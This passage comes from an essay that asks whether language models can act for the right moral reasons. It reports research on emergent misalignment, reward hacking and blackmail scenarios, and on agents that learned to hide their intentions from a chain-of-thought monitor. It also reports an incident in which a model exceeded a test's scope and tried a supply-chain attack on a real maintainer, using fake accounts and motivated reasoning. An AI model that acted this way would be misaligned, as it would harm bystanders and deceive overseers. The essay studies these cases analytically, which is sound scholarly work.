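The comparison resembles Arpaly's case of Jeanne, whose rude remark may be an innocent mistake or may show that she enjoys hurting people. Listeners will expect her to be cruel elsewhere if they learn that she enjoys it, but not if they learn that everybody in her home town talks that way. The models seem to have generalized from the code in a similar way.

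Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why training on bad code changes a model's behaviour on other subjects. On the inference account, the bad code is evidence about its author. Training revises the model's representation of the kind of character it is writing as, and this representation then affects its output on every subject. On the accumulation account, weight changes that help with the bad code happen to affect other behaviour as well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives an explanation close to the inference account, in which training shifts the model away from the competent assistant and towards malicious, subversive or sarcastic characters because they fit the bad code better.

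To test for such a shift, Nadaf had a version of the open model Qwen2.5 read the same answers twice, first after instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after instructions that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The answers were identical, so the difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. Much of this difference was the same across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed this common part throughout training on bad data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. When Nadaf added the common part to a model that had not been trained on the bad data, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

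This is good evidence that something like a character carries the misbehaviour from one subject to another, at least in one fairly small model. Removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method did not isolate the spread. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in four open models. Strengthening individual features of an ordinary model's activity made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

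Such a shift can also be for the better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mentions earlier work in which training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated facts, as if it had taken on a truthful character.

So training on particular acts can change something much more general than those acts, as one would expect if it gave models aims and not just habits. But the experiments do not show that a model wrote insecure code to harm anyone. The researchers supplied the code, and the model learned to predict it. Someone who has read thousands of spiteful letters by one author could write the next one convincingly without feeling any spite. Whether the model has ill will or only represents a character with ill will depends on the theories of desire that distinguish an actor playing Othello from Othello himself.

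The contrast between the two versions is also less consistent than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the legitimate requests and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they worded the questions like the training requests, mentioning class materials and a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. In GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. In Nadaf's own training runs, the first weight update pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more when the code had no innocent explanation. After 375 steps, however, the models trained with the innocent explanation gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the others. The apparent reason for an act can affect what a model learns from it, but the effect varies in size and does not appear in every model.

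### Good conduct that depends on the wording

Mixing good examples into the training data may not correct a bad aim. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, honest conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when they asked it to format its answers as Python code. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. GPT-4o then answered a question about boredom on a road trip normally, but 8.7% of its answers about boredom on a fishing trip were misaligned.

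This differs from Arpaly's fair-weather philanthropist, whose real concern for others gives way to a stronger concern. A request for Python formatting doesn't compete with concern for the user, so shallow concern is a poor explanation of why the answers change. A better explanation is that the formatting leads the model to play a different character. If the model stops playing the honest clerk whenever a customer writes about fish, the clerk's concern for customers may be deep while it lasts, but it is hardly the model's own.

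### Permission to cheat

In reinforcement learning, models often find ways to score well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program may write one that passes the automatic tests without working. Researchers call this reward hacking. Late in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model that learns to reward hack also starts to misbehave in other ways. They used Anthropic's own reinforcement learning setup, in which models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The training included the reasoning, but the grader received only the answer.

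Learning to cheat led to other misconduct. The researchers then used what they call inoculation prompting, which means adding a statement to the training instructions that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for instance that reward hacking is allowed on these tasks. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the wider misalignment.

Permission changes what the conduct expresses. An employee who fools the shop's billing checks is dishonest, but if the manager has asked her to find their weak points, she is doing her job. The study suggests that a model can learn different things from the same trick depending on which of these cases it resembles. As with the insecure code, though, the model may only have inferred what sort of assistant behaves like this, so we shouldn't conclude that it cheated out of contempt for its developers before it had permission and out of obedience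 afterwards.

A simpler explanation is that permission ties the behaviour to the wording of the instructions. Dubiński and colleagues found some support for this. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing was followed by answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when the instruction was present and almost never did otherwise. But some also did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. If those models had understood the original instruction as a reason for the behaviour, they should have treated the opposite instruction as a reason against it.

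Inoculation works better in conditions closer to those at Anthropic. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly. When GPT-4.1 itself had written the training answers, a benign or opposite variant of the instruction produced no misalignment. With the exact instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers.

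### Documents that describe a good model

Developers have begun to give models reasons for good conduct as well as examples of it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, the document that describes how its model Claude should think and behave. According to *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026), the company previously trained Claude on a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. It now tries to teach Claude why it should act in certain ways.

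The goals in OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), included empowering users, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. The last is a self-interested reason, like the shopkeeper's, but it was OpenAI's reason for shaping its models, and the models need not adopt it. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

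Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sees a widening contrast between OpenAI, which relies on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic, which emphasises character and virtue. In the new Model Spec, OpenAI removed a section on loving humanity as part of a cut in style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Anyone who thinks good will is a kind of desire would agree, since loving humanity is much closer to good will than to a way of writing.

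Training on either document could produce another substitute aim, that of doing whatever the document describes. The assistant would then repay customers because that is how Claude or GPT behaves. Arpaly discusses a human counterpart from Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, in which Emma sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen but loses interest once her next lover appears. Arpaly suggests that Emma loves the romance of morality more than morality itself. A model could similarly aim to be the admirable assistant in the text and care little about the customers.

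Devotion to a text can also contain real moral concern. Arpaly describes Hans Miklas, a character in a Klaus Mann novel, who joins the Nazi party when it is still a fringe group. He associates "German honor" with a public life free of corruption. When the party takes power and corruption grows, he publicly denounces the regime, knowing that this will destroy him. Hatred and ignorance had drawn him to the cause, but so had a real concern for justice, as his denunciation showed. A model's attachment to its constitution might likewise be partly an attachment to honesty. We would learn more about whether it is from one case in which the constitution called for something dishonest than from any number of cases in which it was consistent with honesty.

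### Training on conduct compared with training on reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a model reasons adds anything to training it on good examples. It used three fictional scenarios in which a model can pursue a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

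They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted. For a second set, they generated new responses to such scenarios using added instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant resisted in both sets, but in the second it usually gave ethical reasons. In a third set, the user faced the dilemma instead of the assistant and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a careful answer in line with the constitution. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

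| Further training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 3 million | 19% |

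The first set is the closest thing in this research to military drill. It consisted almost entirely of examples of right conduct in situations like those in the test, and it had little effect. The company's released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Training on examples of advice to users transferred better, although giving advice is quite unlike being tempted.

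In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories gave the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and most had nothing to do with blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports a similar result from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Models given explanations of their intended values before training on examples of behaviour kept to those values better, even in situations not covered in training.

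These results make it less likely that the models behave well merely because of drill, but they do not yet show that the models act for the reasons they learned. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the assistant gives the user, not its private deliberation, and an assistant can learn to give good explanations without being motivated by them. More varied training also improves behavior by itself. When the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety training, the models improved faster in the tempting scenarios, even though the tools were of no use in the training tasks and the descriptions contained no moral reasons.

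The model's explanations mix different kinds of reasons. In one scenario, the model learns that Kyle, the employee who is about to wipe it, is having an affair. After the advice training, it refuses to blackmail him. It mentions his privacy and says that threats would be manipulative, and both help make blackmail wrong. But it also says that blackmail "seems to violate my core values and purpose", which is a fact about itself. If only this last reason moved the model, it would treat Kyle well to stay in character.

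Two further findings suggest that the character matters a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model is not fully attached to the Claude character. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

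### Whether deference can be partial good will

In an explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. OpenAI prefers that models follow a ranked set of instructions from the company, developers and users.

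A model that wanted only to follow this ranking might be very safe. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter. But following instructions because they are instructions is not a form of good will.

Deference could have a better motive than obedience. Suppose a user wants help sending an angry email. One assistant helps because the user's instruction ranks highest, and another helps because it is her email and her decision. If respecting people's decisions about their own lives is part of what is right, as Kantians and many others believe, then the second assistant has partial good will, because it wants part of what is right and understands that part correctly. Classical utilitarians would disagree, because they value people's choices only as a means to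 happiness.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes something close to the second assistant. It warns against models that follow instructions only literally or seek immediate approval, and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may tell the user that she could regret the email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

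Respect for people's decisions should also extend to people who give no instructions. Suppose the manager tells the refund assistant to keep any overpayment a customer hasn't noticed. The customer never chose to give the shop $20. An assistant that cares about people's decisions has a reason to object on her behalf, while one that cares only about the decisions of people allowed to instruct it does not. Its concern is limited somewhat like that of Ron, who objects to killing only when the victim is Jewish. The assistant's limit is less arbitrary, since a manager is entitled to decide many things about the shop, but not who owns the $20. OpenAI's other values partly make up for this limit, because one of them, care, includes attention to the circumstances of everyone a model's actions affect.

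A model might also defer because it cares about people and knows that its own judgment could be wrong in ways that nobody can yet check. It would resemble Anna, who follows a trusted friend's advice because she wants what is best for her sister. Its deference would express whatever good will it had. If the manager told it to leave the $20 where it was, it might not override him, but it would tell him that the money was the customer's. An assistant that wanted only to obey would have no reason to mention this.

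## How to tell which reasons a model acts on

An assistant that defers because it cares about customers and one that only obeys would handle most orders the same way. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence of what produces the behaviour as well as a record of it. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a *Nature* paper of February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news magazine of co-author Joshua May's university, a model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them because of morally relevant considerations.

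This notion of competence is very close to Arpaly's right-reasons clause. Kant's shopkeeper performs well when he sets his prices, but he is not competent in this sense because he sets them for profit.

Competence can still exist without moral worth, and vice versa. A political consultant might earn a living by predicting which policies voters will find unfair. Her answers depend on morally relevant facts, but she need not care about any of them. Competence is also a general ability, whereas an act's moral worth depends on the motive behind it. Huck reasons badly about almost every moral question, so he would fail most tests of competence, but he may still deserve credit for protecting Jim.

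### Why right answers are weak evidence

Haas and colleagues describe three challenges to testing competence, one of which is that a model can imitate moral understanding. Language models are trained on the moral puzzles that psychologists and philosophers use, along with other people's comments on them. A model could write that the $20 belongs to the customer only because people usually write this in such cases. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that can't have been in the training data, designed so that guessing what the questioner wants to hear gives the wrong answer. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and very complicated family relationships.

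Moral considerations also interact, which makes testing harder. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. Other details, such as the day of the week, make no difference. Haas and colleagues propose writing each question with details that testers can swap, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model should respond only to the relevant ones. Testers should also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and short-reply formats.

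The last challenge is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so testers may disagree about which details are relevant. Suppose an assistant is less likely to repay rich customers. A utilitarian might think the customer's wealth is relevant, because $20 does a rich person less good. A Kantian would probably say that the money belongs to the customer either way. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can solve this problem, and suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

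May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, but thinks that future ones might be.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose a researcher runs the shop's refund assistant 200 times on each of several versions of an order. In every version, the customer asks only when her parcel will arrive, and the instructions don't mention billing errors or ratings.

In the original version, the shop charged $60 for a $40 kettle. Two figures in the order disagree, and the extra $20 is the customer's, so the assistant could be responding to either fact. The researcher separates them by writing three more versions. In one, the figures disagree, but a note shows that the customer agreed to pay $20 for delivery. In another, the figures agree, but an earlier message shows that she returned a $20 teapot and never got her money back. In the last, the figures agree and the shop owes her nothing.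 These invented numbers show how often the assistant pays her $20:

| | The $20 is the customer's | The $20 is the shop's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures disagree | 92% | 31% |
| Figures agree | 58% | 2% |

The assistant responds to both mismatched figures and the customer's claim. If it responded only to mismatched figures, the rate would be the same across each row, and if it responded only to the claim, the rate would be the same down each column. Changing whose money it is lowers the rate by 61 points when the figures disagree and by 56 when they agree, an average of 58.5. Making the figures agree lowers it by an average of 31.5 points.

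The 31% could reflect a habit of correcting mismatches, or the assistant could have overlooked the note about delivery and believed that the shop owed the customer money. The researcher could ask the assistant, in separate runs, whose money it is. If it nearly always answers correctly, a misunderstanding is less likely, although the question may make the assistant read the order more carefully.

The researcher also changes details that should not matter. Moving the order from Monday to Tuesday changes the rate from 92% to 91%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 200 runs of each version. But when the customer is an occasional buyer instead of a subscriber, the rate falls to 74%, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. Her subscription should make no difference, so the assistant is a little like Ron.

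This kind of test shows which facts affect an assistant's behaviour, but not why they do. If a grader in training rewarded refunds only when customers were owed money, an assistant could reliably refund those customers while caring only about its score. The test also measures a tendency over many runs, whereas moral worth belongs to a single act. Some of the refunds behind the 92% may have been responses to the customer's claim and others to the mismatch.

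A negative result can also mislead. Suppose the instructions had told the assistant to refund any difference it couldn't explain, and the note about delivery were missing. Removing the customer's claim might then change nothing, even if her claim would have been enough to make the assistant refund her without the rule. The researcher therefore leaves rules and ratings out of the instructions.

### Asking models which facts matter

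Few published tests could support conclusions about which reasons a model acts on. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of experts or paid crowd-workers. Kant's self-interested shopkeeper would do well on such a test because he knows what honest people think about prices.

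Of the 69 papers, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. But none investigated whether the justifications "genuinely grounded their verdicts". Another 23 assessed in some way whether models could pick out the morally relevant facts of a case, an ability that Snoswell and colleagues call moral sensitivity. Almost all the papers used short cases in which somebody had already selected those facts. Snoswell and colleagues think selecting them is 99% of the task. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information to search.

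The same three researchers and two colleagues also ran their own test of moral sensitivity in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2026). They gave short stories to six language models and a group of ordinary people, and asked them to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Several hundred other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each of the five tasks.

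The first experiment used stories from published research. Four of the six models were significantly better than the human group at identifying the relevant features, and no model was significantly worse at any task. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. This time, three models were significantly worse than the human group at identifying the relevant features. Using a statistical model, Kilov and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features would beat the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment but only 41% in the second. The models still did about as well as people at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

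The reversal suggests that familiar, tidy cases had made the models look better than they were. The size of the gap is less certain, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best human answer to each story and the judges may have been responding partly to style. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than anyone else, but this may reflect how the judges scored answers more than how well the philosophers reasoned.

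The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Cosmos Institute's essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes current systems as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". Low scores can have uninteresting causes too. RIET Lab tested how well twelve leading models apply a moral principle to a case, and concluded that much of their poor performance came from the output format and the framing of the task.

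Even if a model listed every relevant feature when asked, that would show only that it can identify them when prompted. Unprompted attention is a better sign of concern, as when the refund assistant notices an overcharge that the customer hasn't mentioned. But this still wouldn't show that the customer's claim to the money motivates the assistant, since a dishonest clerk could notice the same overcharge and keep quiet.

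### Whether written reasoning gives the real cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. If this text recorded the reasons the model acted on, we would have little need for indirect tests. Such a record would have to be faithful, which *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines as identifying all the factors that caused the decision and correctly describing how they worked together.

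Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the model switches to the hinted answer but its written reasoning hardly changes and never mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that when models trained with reinforcement learning to reason relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

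*Faithfulness as Information Flow* separates two conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer, and necessary, meaning that the model uses it. A rationalization can look sufficient because it fits the answer. Researchers can test for necessity by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way.

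Other evidence comes from tracing a model's internal computation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. In some cases, the model had been given an answer and made up plausible steps leading to it. The researchers could see this in its internal activity but not in the text it wrote.

However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A model may need to write down its plan for a complicated series of actions. A $20 refund takes no such planning, so the reasons the assistant writes down are weaker evidence of why it paid.

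*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a way to test a model's stated reasons. Researchers note which factors the model called decisive, change them, and check whether its decision changes as its reasoning implied. Suppose the refund assistant writes, "I am returning the $20 because it belongs to the customer." In the invented test, the refund rate falls from 92% to 31% when the money belongs to the shop, so the explanation is largely accurate. But it leaves out the subscription, which made a difference of 18 points.

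*Position* suggests that developers could also use such comparisons to train models to explain themselves more faithfully. Developers would have to be careful about what they reward. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* mentions an experiment in which a second model monitored an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Under too much pressure from training, agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

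### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its explanations. If some pattern of activity appears whenever the money is the customer's, the model may represent this fact. But the pattern could be a by-product that has no influence on the refund, so researchers also need to change the pattern and see whether the refund changes.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether the concepts behind a model's written reasoning also produce its answer. They look for internal concepts that are active both when the model reasons in writing and when it answers directly, then remove these shared concepts and measure how far the probability of the answer drops. The drop varies greatly by layer and is largest in the middle-to-late layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that even a close match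 between the concepts behind the reasoning and those behind the answer is not enough to show that the reasoning is faithful, and that only removing the shared concepts shows whether they produce the answer.

This method could help test the hardest requirement for moral worth, that the customer's claim matter to the assistant for its own sake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing the assistant's representation of whose money it is cuts the probability of a refund from 0.92 to 0.20, while removing its representations of customers' ratings and graders' scores leaves the probability at 0.91. If the assistant repaid customers to get good ratings, the second removal should have made a refund noticeably less likely. The result would be good evidence that the refund does not depend on ratings or scores.

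This experiment would not be conclusive. The pattern that the researcher labels "whose money it is" might instead track how surprised the customer would be by the charge. The assistant might also represent ratings in several places, of which the researcher removed only one. And a drilled habit can depend on a representation of ownership without any desire behind it, so whether such an assistant *wants* customers to have their money still depends on which theory of desire is correct.

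### An attack on a software maintainer

Some recent evidence about which reasons a model acts on comes from a security test that went wrong. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations.

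In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the real target might use. It submitted malicious code to a project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

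While attacking, Mythos 5 described the people involved as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it had believed this, its error would have been a mistake of fact. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of earlier work that models rely on during long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

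With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote in most samples that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. This is a changed-feature test, and whether the maintainer is real is a highly relevant feature. If concern for the maintainer had noticeably restrained Mythos 5, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made it attack less often.

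The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the same summary, and Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 samples. They found it worrying that the section did not always work, but the fact that it usually did matters more for the question of motive, because it shows that information in the summary could stop the model. A prohibition affected the model's conduct far more than the fact that someone would get hurt. The section may have been harder to overlook than facts scattered through a long summary, but the model's answers to direct questions show that it could take those facts in.

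Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who used Claude would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

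They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is a drive to complete the task, though they admit this is hard to establish. If they are right, Arpaly's account does not excuse the agent's action as an honest mistake, because an agent that cared about the maintainer would have examined such convenient arguments more carefully.

Nothing in the analysis suggests that Mythos 5 wanted the maintainer to suffer, so the behaviour looks more like indifference than ill will, if a model can have either. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the experiment on other models. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In a review of several incidents, Anthropic similarly describes "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

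The replays were simulations, and a model that suspected this could have attacked without being indifferent to anyone. That can't excuse the original attack, which was on a real person, but it makes the replays weaker evidence of what the model would do to someone it believed was real. The gap between what models say and what they do also depends partly on the question. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

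### Models that held back

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios in which a similar attack on an outsider could help with the task. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code. When a model did not go through with an attack, they looked for the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
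|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but GPT-5.5's written reasoning mostly gives obstacles as the reason it held back. If that reasoning is accurate, GPT-5.5 deserves no more credit for its record than a burglar deserves for passing a house because the door is locked.

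The other stated reason combines two motives that the right-reasons account keeps apart, staying within what the testers asked for and avoiding the harm an attack would do to someone. In one excerpt, Opus 5 called such an attack "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". Respecting the limits of a task can be part of doing right, but a model that acted only on those limits would have no reason to refuse if the testers widened them to include the maintainer.

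Some models may also have behaved well because they suspected that their conduct was being tested. The newer Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, raised this suspicion in their reasoning much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether these models are better behaved or better at recognizing tests. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because it wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

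### Good motives with bad explanations

Mythos 5 is in one way the reverse of Huck, who protects Jim even though his principles require him to hand Jim over. Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked about the attack, but it carried out the attack. Moral worth depends on what moves an agent, so Huck earns credit despite his opinions, and Mythos 5 earns none for its correct answers. It is more like Arpaly's example of a person who holds liberal opinions but crosses the road to avoid someone of another race.

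The comparison is not exact. Huck has his principles in mind and feels the conflict while he lies to the slave hunters. Mythos 5 gave its answers in separate runs, so during the attack it may have made no judgment about the maintainer to act against. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

Huck's case also shows why researchers shouldn't treat an unfaithful explanation as proof of a bad motive. He explains his lie as weakness. If Arpaly is right about him, this explanation is false and leaves out the factor that mattered most, that Jim is a person. Huck would fail any test of faithfulness, but he would still have acted for the right reason. A reason can move someone who can't report it accurately because he doesn't know it moved him or lacks the concepts to describe it. Huck lacks the concepts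 because the only moral vocabulary he has learned is that of a slave-owning society.

A model could be in Huck's position. Suppose training has taught an assistant to cite the shop's policy whenever it explains a refund, because managers like that. A researcher deletes the policy from its instructions, and in this invented case the refund rate falls only from 90% to 88%. The researcher then restores the policy but changes the case so that the $20 belongs to the shop rather than the customer, and the rate falls to 5%. The assistant's explanation is false, since the policy makes almost no difference. It behaves as one would expect if it were responding to the customer's claim to the money.

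Unfaithful explanations are still a serious problem for monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that motivated reasoning can make misbehaviour harder to catch. They cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate Mythos 5 incident, which found that the company's own monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning offered a justification for it. But Mythos 5's bad arguments are not the main evidence that it lacked concern in the attack on the maintainer. A model that gave no explanation would be open to the same criticism if it attacked just as often after learning that its victim was real.

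## Whether acting for moral reasons requires consciousness

Testing which reasons a model acts on makes sense only if a machine can act for reasons. Some philosophers deny that it can, often because they think machines are not conscious. They mean phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as the pain of touching a hot stove. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) distinguishes this from access consciousness, which a mental state has if memory, reasoning and other processes can use its contents. A refund assistant that finds an overcharge and uses it to decide what to do has something like access to that fact, whether or not it feels anything.

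### The argument against autonomous weapons

An early use of the right-reasons idea against machines appeared in the debate over weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Most objections to these weapons concerned defects that engineers might one day fix, such as mistaking civilians for soldiers. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that would hold even if the weapons worked perfectly. Madock (2024) explains in *Robot warfare* that they offer two independent arguments.

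If machines can only follow a code, they can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment can be codified. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) quotes the philosopher John McDowell's reason for doubting that it can. McDowell held that however subtle the rules were, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong. Purves and colleagues do not commit to a view of what moral judgment requires instead, but the candidates they mention include practical wisdom and phenomenal consciousness, and they think a programmed machine could have neither.

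The other argument grants that a machine might make moral decisions as well as people do, but denies that it would make them for the right reasons:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death should act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take some fact as a reason. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, this means having a belief-like attitude that the fact counts in favour of the act.
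3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting machines make these decisions.

Sandis (2021) points out in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* that a robot's programming and surroundings explain what it does. Purves and colleagues can accept this, because they deny only that the robot acts on any consideration.

*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) quotes at length a passage that compares autonomous weapons to a sociopathic soldier. The soldier gets no pleasure from harming people, but he never treats the harm as a reason against an act. When a neighbouring state invades his country, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills scores of enemy soldiers while obeying the rules about sparing civilians and using proportionate force. According to the passage, anyone troubled by sending this man to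 war should be just as troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

In a note, Purves and colleagues restate their objection to autonomous weapons using Markovits's thesis that morally worthy acts are those done for the reasons that make them right. On this version, the weapons are objectionable because they cannot perform morally worthy acts.

But an act can lack moral worth and still be right, like the honest pricing of Kant's shopkeeper. The objection to using the weapons therefore depends on the first step, which Dombrovszki doubts. Just war theory, the traditional account of when and how states may fight, requires those who start a war to have the right intention. Dombrovszki thinks it may be enough if commanders also have it when they give their orders, whatever the motives of the soldiers who carry them out.

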